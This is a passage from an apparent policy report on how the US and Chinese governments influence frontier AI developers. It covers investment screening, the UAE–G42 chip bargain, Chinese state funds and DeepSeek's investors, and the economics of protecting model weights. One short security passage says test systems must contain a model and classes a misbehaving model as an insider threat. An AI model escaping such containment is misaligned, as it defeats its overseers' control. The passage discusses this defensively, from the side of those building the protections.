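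The committee can approve a deal on conditions, such as requiring the company to keep the investor away from certain data, appoint a security officer whom the government approves, or pay for an outside monitor. A company that breaks these conditions can face a large penalty. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German, for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data. T-Mobile had accepted the conditions when it bought its competitor Sprint.

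This is closer to what governments want from AI developers than anything the Pentagon obtained through its contracts. But the committee can set conditions only if it has a deal to review. A frontier developer probably counts as a sensitive company, but a fund that buys 2% of its shares on a stock exchange gets none of the three rights. If MGX had negotiated an observer's seat or technical briefings when it invested in one of Anthropic's private rounds, the committee could have reviewed the investment.

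The exemption serves a sensible purpose by letting developers raise foreign money quickly and discouraging investors from asking for technical access. It doesn't deal with what Amodei calls "soft power", because an investor without any formal rights can still hint at withdrawing from the next funding round.

The committee can review a foreign takeover of an existing data centre company such as Aligned, but generally not a foreign investor's construction of a new data centre, unless the site is close to a military base or another sensitive place. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster process for investors from allied countries, on condition that they limit their ties to adversaries such as China. The order let the government offer quick approval as part of a bargain.

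### American money going to China

The Treasury has controlled some American investment in Chinese technology since 2 January 2025. Its programme covers AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, and applies to companies from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. For AI, the investor's duty depends on what the system is for and how many calculations the company used to train it:

| The Chinese company's AI system | Duty of the American investor |
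|---|---|
| Intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | May not invest |
| Trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | May not invest |
| Trained mainly on biological sequences, with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | May not invest |
| Trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or intended for cybersecurity or controlling robots | Must report within 30 days of the deal |

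DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model released in December 2024, shows where these limits fall. Training takes about six operations for each parameter the model uses and each token (a piece of a word) it reads. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

This is only a third of the limit for a ban. If DeepSeek had wanted American investors, they could have bought shares and reported the deal afterwards, as long as the model wasn't intended for one of the banned uses. A company that uses computing more efficiently can stay under this limit more easily, as it can with the chip thresholds.

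Investors can also argue that a company isn't developing a model. In 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a company with Chinese founders whose AI agent ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's. Press reports said that Benchmark's lawyers had considered the deal exempt partly because Manus wasn't developing its own model, and that the Treasury asked about the deal anyway.

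Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the technologies covered, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro's government to the countries covered. It gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new rules.

American venture money had largely left China before President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023. Deals with US investors fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters published that month. Investors had other reasons to leave, including Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies. Some may have anticipated American restrictions, but the rule can't have caused the fall because it took effect more than two years later. It is more likely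 to stop American investors from returning now that Chinese models have improved.

The programme also can't stop foreign investors from replacing American ones. In 2024 a fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company invested in Zhipu, one of China's leading developers. American investment law doesn't apply to that fund, but a Gulf state that wants American chips has a reason to listen if American officials object.

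### The bargain with the UAE

The Biden administration had already used chips to influence Emirati investment. In early 2024, G42 said it had sold its Chinese holdings, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) treats the partnership as an attempt to draw the UAE away from Chinese technology, but the two companies later scaled back some of their ambitions.

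In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to a much bigger exchange:

| Date | What Washington gave | What the UAE gave or promised |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Support for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi | To fund American data centres at least as large and powerful |
| November 2025 | Permission for G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent | Security and reporting requirements |
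| February 2026 | Public praise for G42's security plans | A voluntary system for tracking chips |
| July 2026 | Chips without a licence for G42 and other approved buyers | Military help against Iran, which the government cited as one of its reasons |

Based on Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $220 billion, and matching it in the United States would cost the UAE about the same again. The UAE has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's annual economic output, so the UAE may not invest the full amount.

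Licensing and construction have fallen far short of what the two sides announced. Press reports in May 2025 said that the UAE might import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November, G42 got permission for 35,000. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, these would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the campus's planned power capacity. Microsoft had separate licences for its own data centres. OpenAI and its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts of the campus in 2026.

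Saudi Arabia made a similar deal. The Saudi company Humain got permission to buy the same number of chips as G42 on the same day. But the July 2026 rule covers only the UAE, so Humain still needed a licence to buy more.

### Chips without a licence

The new rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies operating in the country can also do so: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic isn't on the list, although MGX owns part of the company. Other buyers still need a licence, but the Commerce Department said it would look favourably on applications involving MGX.

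Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* cautions that press coverage overstated the change. The rule mostly widens access to licence exceptions, which have their own conditions. But the listed buyers can buy AI chips without a licence, and the rule doesn't require them to invest a minimum amount or meet a security standard for their data centres to do so.

G42 and Core42 keep this status only until 6 April 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" or the department renews it. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause. Becoming a U.S. company could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares to Americans, or putting only the sensitive parts under American control. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in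 Iran* reports that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become mostly American-owned.

American ownership would give the US government more power to punish G42, because American courts could more easily reach the company's executives and assets. It would also hurt G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep their data under their own control, but American investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

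### Who can check

The US government can count the chips it licenses, but it has more difficulty checking who uses them, because customers in other countries can rent them remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an export control officer in the UAE, one of the world's busiest trading hubs, but that officer also has to watch for other sensitive goods being diverted through the country.

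In February 2026, G42 announced a voluntary plan to develop a system for securing its American chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and verify who its users were, which could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access, as Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. American companies that run data centres on the campus can also see who their own customers are, but they want to keep selling there.

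Officials can ask questions and attach conditions each time a company applies for a licence, and the department expects the July rule to reduce applications by about 50 a year. A company must still apply to join the approved list. The commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decides within 30 days. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help to review chip licences, have no stated role. Approved companies must still follow rules on who may use the chips and for what, so G42 can't freely resell them to the Chinese military.

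The promised investment is also hard to verify. The July rule mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati direct investment in the United States, whereas official American statistics have put it in the tens of billions. The larger figure may include ordinary shareholdings or money that has only been promised. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-control lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders don't know everything the two governments have agreed or how the parts are linked.

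Officials also need to know how much the UAE would have invested anyway. If an Emirati fund already plans to invest $10 billion in American AI because it expects a good return, a licence condition requiring $12 billion attracts only $2 billion more. MGX's gain on Anthropic suggests that it needed little inducement to invest.

### Who depends on whom

The Emirati company G42 gave up Chinese investments and equipment before it received American chips, and it may give up its nationality to keep receiving them. Few other policy instruments have changed a company as much as these conditions on access to chips. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend using access to American technology in this way and including basic security conditions in approvals for AI infrastructure.

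The bargain also gives Washington reasons not to punish the UAE. EnterpriseAM notes that the UAE is a big investor in American developers, and that G42's investors, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, have influence in Washington. The money alone probably isn't decisive, because MGX's planned $10 billion a year is about 2.4% of the $416.6 billion that AI companies had raised by early July 2026. But the UAE's money would be harder to replace if other investors became nervous. The UAE also hosts American military bases.

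The Trump family's business interests create another possible reason for leniency. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the UAE's part in the Iran war could plausibly explain the July decision by itself. Still, if G42 thinks these ties protect it, it will expect a lower chance p of being punished, which reduces American leverage.

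Computing power is also harder for the United States to protect in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. The UAE had to intercept hundreds of missiles during the war with Iran. If an American developer serves customers from the campus, it may have to keep a copy of its model weights there, and a system that tracks chips wouldn't stop someone from stealing the weights.

If the US doesn't sell chips to the UAE, the UAE might still get AI from elsewhere. Microsoft and Nvidia opposed the Biden administration's stricter limits, arguing that customers would turn to China. That threat is weak while Huawei can't meet demand in China, but it could become stronger if Chinese production grows.

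The US government can't easily take back a chip once Nvidia has delivered it, but it can block sales of the next generation. This gives it leverage for as long as the UAE wants newer chips. The April 2027 deadline preserves some of that leverage, but also gives G42 a reason to buy as many chips as it can before then.

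## How China's government directs AI investment

The US government has leverage over G42 because it can deny the company chips. The Chinese government can't supply its own developers with chips as good, but it owns banks, telecom companies and investment funds, and Chinese courts rarely overturn its orders. If the Chinese government also struggles to influence frontier developers, the cause is probably something about AI itself, and if it doesn't, the US government's difficulty more likely comes from weaknesses specific to the United States.

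### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund is a pool of public money meant to draw other investors into industries the government favours. According to *China in Transition*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, these funds usually last 10 to 20 years, and every level of government, down to the counties, set them up after 2015.

A government guidance fund typically puts money into a smaller sub-fund run by a professional manager. The manager raises the rest from companies, banks and other investors, chooses start-ups and later sells the shares. The contract sets policy targets, such as a minimum percentage of the money that must go to early-stage companies. Suppose a guidance fund puts 200 million yuan into a sub-fund, other investors add 800 million, and the contract requires 70% of the total to go to early-stage companies. The government has then directed 700 million yuan to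 those companies by investing 200 million, although the other investors might have backed some of them anyway.

China launched its national venture guidance fund in December 2025 with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) of central government money. It aims to mobilise 1 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). The money goes first to three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong, which then put most of it into sub-funds.

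*China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua, says that the government sets the fund's policy direction and professional managers make the investments. The fund doesn't require managers to invest in a particular place, as local funds commonly do. It has a 20-year life, with ten years to invest and ten to sell, according to 金 (2026), in *从基础研究重大专项到551亿创投基金，长三角如何接力科创*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

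The trillion-yuan figure looks optimistic. Officials expect more than 600 sub-funds, but their average size is capped at 1 billion yuan, so 600 of them could hold at most 600 billion. A similar fund in Shanghai put 4.71 billion yuan into 17 sub-funds that are expected to reach 23 billion in total, or 4.9 times as much, according to *Shanghai's FoF Gets New Investment With 17 Sub-Funds* (Wang, 2026). The three regional funds registered contributions of about 122 billion yuan in total, according to *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (GMT8 Press, 2025). At Shanghai's ratio, that would also produce roughly 600 billion.

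### Announced money and spent money

The Shanghai-area regional fund manages 55.1 billion yuan. By the end of October 2026, it had made final decisions to invest 5.6 billion yuan, about a tenth of its size, in 19 sub-funds and seven companies or projects. Proposals under formal consideration totaled 18.5 billion yuan, probably including the 5.6 billion. The money for sub-funds may not have reached start-ups yet, because each sub-fund still has to find companies to back.

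The Beijing-area fund made its first payment by March 2026, after signing contracts with four sub-funds and one company or project (GMT8 Press, *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds, Tianjin landed the first batch*, 2026). By early July, it had reached only preliminary agreements with nine more managers (姚, *一周产业基金｜京津冀基金与九只子基金达成合作意向，多地跨区域产业基金相继设立*, 2026).

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, invests in semiconductors. Its first phase, in 2014, raised 138.7 billion yuan. Three years later it had committed 106.3 billion yuan and paid out 79.4 billion, or 57% of the money raised. The third phase, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan and a 15-year term.

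By January 2025, the Big Fund's third phase had committed about 224 billion yuan to three other state funds. One of these, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, has about 60 billion yuan. Nearly all of that comes from the Big Fund, so adding the two funds' announced sizes would count that money twice.

| Fund | Announced size | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| National venture guidance fund | 100 billion yuan of central money, 1 trillion targeted | 5.6 billion approved by the largest regional fund |
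| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan | about 224 billion promised to other state funds |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | about 1 billion invested in DeepSeek, among other deals |

The venture guidance fund is designed to back small start-ups, not to pay for frontier models. It targets companies worth less than 500 million yuan and invests no more than 50 million yuan in each, according to *China Launches Three Hard-Tech VC Funds Under New National Guidance Program* on Particle.news, a news aggregator relaying state media. The developer DeepSeek recently raised about 2,000 times that investment limit in one funding round.

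Policy banks, which lend for government purposes, provide much larger sums. According to Xinhua's *China issues 800 bln yuan via financial instruments to expand investment* (2026), three of them allocated 800 billion yuan in 2026 to projects that lacked capital of their own. This capital lets a project borrow the rest from ordinary banks. The China Development Bank supplied 365 billion yuan, less than 7% of the 5.5 trillion yuan cost of the projects it funded.

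AI and the digital economy received a large share of the money, but Xinhua groups them with other sectors such as green energy and biomedicine, so the amount for AI alone is unclear. The banks also still have to put much of the money into construction.

### Who pays for Chinese frontier AI

State money dominates China's venture market. *China's private equity and venture capital fundraising jumps 79.8% in H1* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that state-backed investors supplied 74% of the 559 billion yuan that funds raised in the first half of 2026. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) gives a share of more than 90% for 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. The two sources probably use different definitions, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't show that the state's share fell.

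Neither figure includes what the biggest technology companies spend from their own earnings. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, an average of about 127 billion a year. Tencent's capital expenditure in 2025 was about 79 billion yuan. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026, according to press reports in December 2025.

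Together that is roughly 366 billion yuan a year, or 1 billion a day. The Shanghai-area fund has approved 5.6 billion yuan of investments, which would cover less than six days at that rate. The fund also backs medicine, aerospace and other industries.

The 366 billion yuan is about $54 billion, or a fourteenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, attributes Chinese developers' shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited capital.

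The stock market supplies much less money. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million when the two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Shanghai's state fund had already backed MiniMax, and state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put money into Zhipu within a few weeks of one another in 2025.

Most of the money for Chinese frontier AI is therefore private, but the exact share can't be calculated because funding rounds and capital expenditure overlap, for the same reason as in the United States. State-owned companies also build data centres that developers can rent. China Mobile alone planned to spend about 37 billion yuan on computing in 2025.

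### DeepSeek's investors and their missing votes

DeepSeek became one of China's leading developers without a state programme. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a trading firm that used computers to choose investments. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted them in 2022, and its profits paid for DeepSeek's research. DeepSeek refused outside capital for years, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. It dropped this policy in 2026 because it needed more computing capacity and wanted to improve employee benefits.

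In May, Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) named the national AI fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek's funding round. When the round closed in June, the fund had put in only about $150 million of the $7.4 billion raised, or 2%, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors.

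The state fund got much better terms than the other investors. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up. The state fund bought its shares directly and kept its voting rights.

At a valuation of about $50 billion, $150 million buys roughly 0.3% of the company, too little to block its decisions. But a direct shareholder in a Chinese company can normally inspect its accounts and board decisions, while an investor in a partnership has much less access. The stake may therefore give the fund more information than control.

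DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The state supplied more than a fifth of the money, and state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom invested, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. National-level funds got votes, but again most other outside investors did not. Investors could barely negotiate the terms, and some state investors stayed out because they wouldn't join the partnership.

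So many investors wanted shares in DeepSeek that it could dictate terms even to state companies, much as Anthropic did with MGX. But DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. The listing needs approval from the exchange and the securities regulator, so officials can delay it even if the state owns no shares.

### Vouchers, electricity and chips

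In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computers. The vouchers could matter a lot to a small start-up, but Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend that much in less than a day.

Cheap electricity helps larger companies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for some large data centres, but only if they used Chinese chips.

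A 100-megawatt data centre that ran Nvidia chips all year and paid 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour would have an electricity bill of about 526 million yuan. If Chinese chips needed 40% more electricity for the same work but a subsidy halved the price, the bill would be 368 million yuan. The operator would save 158 million yuan, or about $23 million, a year, which is small beside the $4.4 billion cost of such a centre, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the United States. The subsidy mainly makes up for the extra electricity, and probably wouldn't persuade a company to accept chips it found much worse.

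China's larger advantage is that it can build power stations quickly. Chan reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. Chinese developers are less likely to have to wait for a grid connection, but they may not have enough good chips to use the power.

Beijing also puts direct pressure on chip buyers. It has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. A private company using its own money has more freedom, though it may still need permits and government customers.

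According to Chan, Chinese companies' share of the domestic AI chip market reached nearly 41% in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. American export controls explain part of that change, so it can't all be attributed to Beijing's influence.

Developers have also resisted. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that after persistent technical failures the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, can run on Huawei chips, so the pressure may have had some effect once the chips improved.

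### Shares with special rights

The Chinese government sometimes takes a stake of about 1% in a company's subsidiary that comes with special rights, often including a board seat. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. In 2023, a similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. The national AI fund's shares in DeepSeek are a milder recent case, since reports mention voting rights but no veto or board seat.

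A small government stake in a company costs little and gives the government power through the rights attached to it, as with the American golden share in U.S. Steel. At ByteDance and Alibaba, officials mainly wanted influence over online content. A government-appointed director could also ask about investment or security, but outsiders can't see how often that happens.

### Travel, takeovers and foreign money

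The Chinese government has also intervened in the sale of an AI company that had moved abroad. Manus, an AI agent company that Benchmark backed in 2025, had relocated to Singapore under its Chinese founders. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced an investigation in January 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review. In April the government prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it.

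The threatened loss L in the inequality C ≤ B + pL included the founders' freedom to travel. A company can change its legal home fairly easily, but its founders may have family, staff and property in China. The US government has no routine way to stop an AI researcher from leaving the country during a merger review.

China's government also has some control over who may invest. The press reported in April 2026 that regulators had told several AI companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American money unless officials approved it. American rules on outbound investment were already discouraging some of the same deals. Leia Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 but about 20% in 2023, before either restriction took effect.

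Some foreign investors have moved from offshore dollar funds to partnerships with local governments, according to Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups*.

New rules also tighten screening of domestic private investors by requiring local financial and securities regulators to assess a fund before it can register as a business. China Money Network's *China’s Venture Ecosystem Faces Transformation Amid Stricter Regulations and State Capital Influence* (2026) reports that no private equity or venture fund manager won approval in June 2026, the first such month in 12 years. One month without approvals may reflect a backlog, but if the halt continues, start-ups will depend more on state money.

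### Is the Party in command?

Segal has little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party controls the country's AI effort. In his account, it chooses the long-term goals and steers private companies towards them. He also considers the stable relationship between the state and companies an advantage for China. The Manus case and Beijing's hold on Nvidia purchases support his claim that the Party is in command, because companies gave up deals they wanted.

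The second claim is weaker. In 2020 regulators stopped the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin, and a long crackdown on technology companies followed. Investors who lost money during this period may not have seen the relationship as stable. Companies can obey an unpredictable government, but they may invest less.

Central direction doesn't prevent waste at lower levels. In Wuhan, a chip company called HSMC promised a 128-billion-yuan factory and collapsed without producing a commercial chip. In 2022, investigators detained several people connected with the Big Fund, including its chief executive. In July 2025, Xi Jinping, China's leader, publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

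Local governments still have reasons to invest. Each wants the jobs and taxes from the next successful company, and an official who ignores a national priority may look disloyal. In one weekly round-up a year after Xi's question, 姚 listed a 5-billion-yuan chip fund in Wuhan, a fund for semiconductors and other industries in Xianyang, and technology funds in several other cities. Wuhan's high-tech zone expects its four new funds, worth 18 billion yuan, to help bring about more than 300 billion yuan of investment by 2030.

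Leia Wang reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. She thinks this more likely reflects industrial policy than an approaching market correction, since Beijing also used state capital to build its solar and electric vehicle industries. Many of the 80,000 may also have been tiny or had little to do with AI.

The comparison with solar panels seems less convincing for frontier models. Hundreds of subsidised manufacturers could compete to make panels cheaper, and the survivors benefited. A frontier developer needs thousands of scarce chips working together, so spreading money across many cities can leave every project too small to compete.

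### Which levers are stronger than in the United States

| Decision | Chinese government | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Which start-ups get venture money | Strong, through state investors and fund approvals | Weak |
| How much leading companies spend on computing | Limited, because they use mostly private money | Limited, for the same reason |
| Which chips developers can get | Can refuse imports but can't replace them all | Can refuse exports |
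| How quickly data centres get power | Strong | Divided among states, utilities and federal agencies |
| Whether a foreign company can buy a developer | Strong | Strong |
| Whether a developer can take small foreign investments | Strong | Weak if the investor is passive |
| Whether key staff can travel | Strong | Weak |

Both governments' limited influence over spending seems to come from AI's cost and its commercial market. They depend on companies that earn enough, or attract enough investors, to pay for their own computing. The American government has weaker control than China's over people and small foreign investments because of its legal system. A Chinese company has little hope that a judge will suspend an order, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic, so it expects a higher chance p that a threat will hold.

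China also requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, a standing check that the US lacks. The assessment largely covers content, including politics, so it gives the state little reason to demand better protection of model weights from companies such as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights.

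## What determines how much AI developers spend on security

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it has little reason to protect them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, and each decides largely for itself how much to spend on protecting them. Spending depends mostly on how much of the damage from a theft the company itself would suffer, and on how much the protection would slow its work.

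### What developers have to protect

A model's weights contain the result of all the computing, data and research that went into it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reports that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Anyone who copied the weights would pay only to run the model, and could use it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

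A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, so limiting the rate of outgoing data can make them slow to steal. Copying 2 terabytes takes 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. A cap of 1 megabyte a second increases this to 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could match, on its existing chips, what would otherwise take eight times as many. That would undo part of the effect of chip export controls. An insight can be small enough to pass on in a conversation, so a cap on outgoing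 data doesn't protect it. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few employees know the whole method.

Developers also have to secure the systems they use to test models. They often give a model tools and switch off some of its safeguards to find out what it can do, so the test system has to contain the model as well as keep outsiders out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, although the first draft has no defences designed specifically against this threat.

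### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described a level of security to match each class:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
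| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that resists copying, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

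RAND's security levels are expert judgements. RAND says that a system at SL2, SL3 or SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant to stop, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

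Extra spending on one part of security doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as a second, less secure copy of the weights. RAND concluded that SL5 could not be achieved in 2024, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### What developers had achieved by 2026

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated in July 2025 that no company met SL3. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced perhaps had some SL4 measures. The task force is a non-profit that brings together security staff from developers, data centre companies and government. The two estimates roughly agree, but both are outsiders' judgements, since developers don't publish their level.

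Developers' security promises at the time were modest. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2) for a model that could substantially help somebody cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI attached no concrete security measures to a similar threshold. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it tightened security for a new Claude model because it couldn't rule out that the model could help people develop biological weapons. It capped outgoing data, among other measures, but didn't design them to stop a determined state.

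By March 2026, senior security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI had contributed to the task force's draft standard for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The officials' participation suggests they take the threat seriously, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

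SL5 protection may also come too late. Thiergart and colleagues think it matters most for a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### What the highest levels cost

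Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would require tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres themselves. One gigawatt of ordinary data centre capacity already costs about $44 billion, so the estimate is little help in working out what the security alone would cost.

The loss of speed may matter more to developers. Under the draft standard, each system that holds the weights has to sit in a single facility, inside a network with no outside connections. Staff would carry large data transfers between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites, because the sites could exchange results only perhaps once a day. Two people would have to be present for sensitive work, and engineers couldn't simply plug in a laptop to fix an urgent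 fault. Some of RAND's experts also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

Suppose a new model earns a developer an extra $3 billion during the six months before competitors catch up. If security work delays the release by a month and competitors still catch up on the same date, the developer loses about $500 million, even if the security equipment was free.

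Some of the protection isn't available at any price yet. The draft standard requires AI chips that keep the weights safe even if someone has taken over the host computer or physically attacked the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement. New security features take years to design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to persuade Nvidia now.

Protecting training methods at the top levels would disrupt daily work even more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which could make it harder to hire people used to publishing their work. Their two lowest levels impose little burden and overlap with ordinary good practice. A developer can therefore go from poor to decent security with fairly little burden, but each step after that adds much more.

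### Why a developer may decline a worthwhile measure

A theft also harms people outside the company, and the developer has no financial reason to count that harm. Economists call such a cost an externality. In this invented example, a security measure costs $500 million and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points:

| | Developer | Society as a whole, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
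| Loss if a theft occurs | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss avoided (10%) | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of the measure | $500 million | $500 million |
| Net result | −$300 million | +$1.5 billion |

The developer declines, although society's gain after subtracting the measure's cost would be three times that cost. A government can make up the shortfall with anything worth $300 million to the developer. It could pay a $300 million subsidy, or make the developer liable for an extra $3 billion if a theft happens, since 10% of $3 billion is $300 million. It could also withhold a licence worth $300 million until the measure is in place. A combination works equally well, such as a $100 million subsidy, $1 billion of liability and a licence condition worth $100 million.

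Liability is the least reliable of these, because a thief can copy weights without anyone noticing. If only half of thefts are discovered, liability would have to be $6 billion to have the same effect, and a young developer might go bankrupt before paying it.

The developer's own loss can be much smaller than $2 billion. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a future war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has almost no commercial reason to look for the weakness.

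Competition makes the problem worse. Nevo argues that a developer that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that don't. Suppose only $200 million of the measure's cost is equipment, and the other $300 million is sales lost to faster rivals. If every developer had to adopt the measure at the same time, none would lose those sales to rivals, and the cost would fall to $200 million. That equals the developer's expected benefit, so it would break even without a subsidy. Such a rule works less well if customers can switch to Chinese models or free open-weight ones that don't have to follow it.

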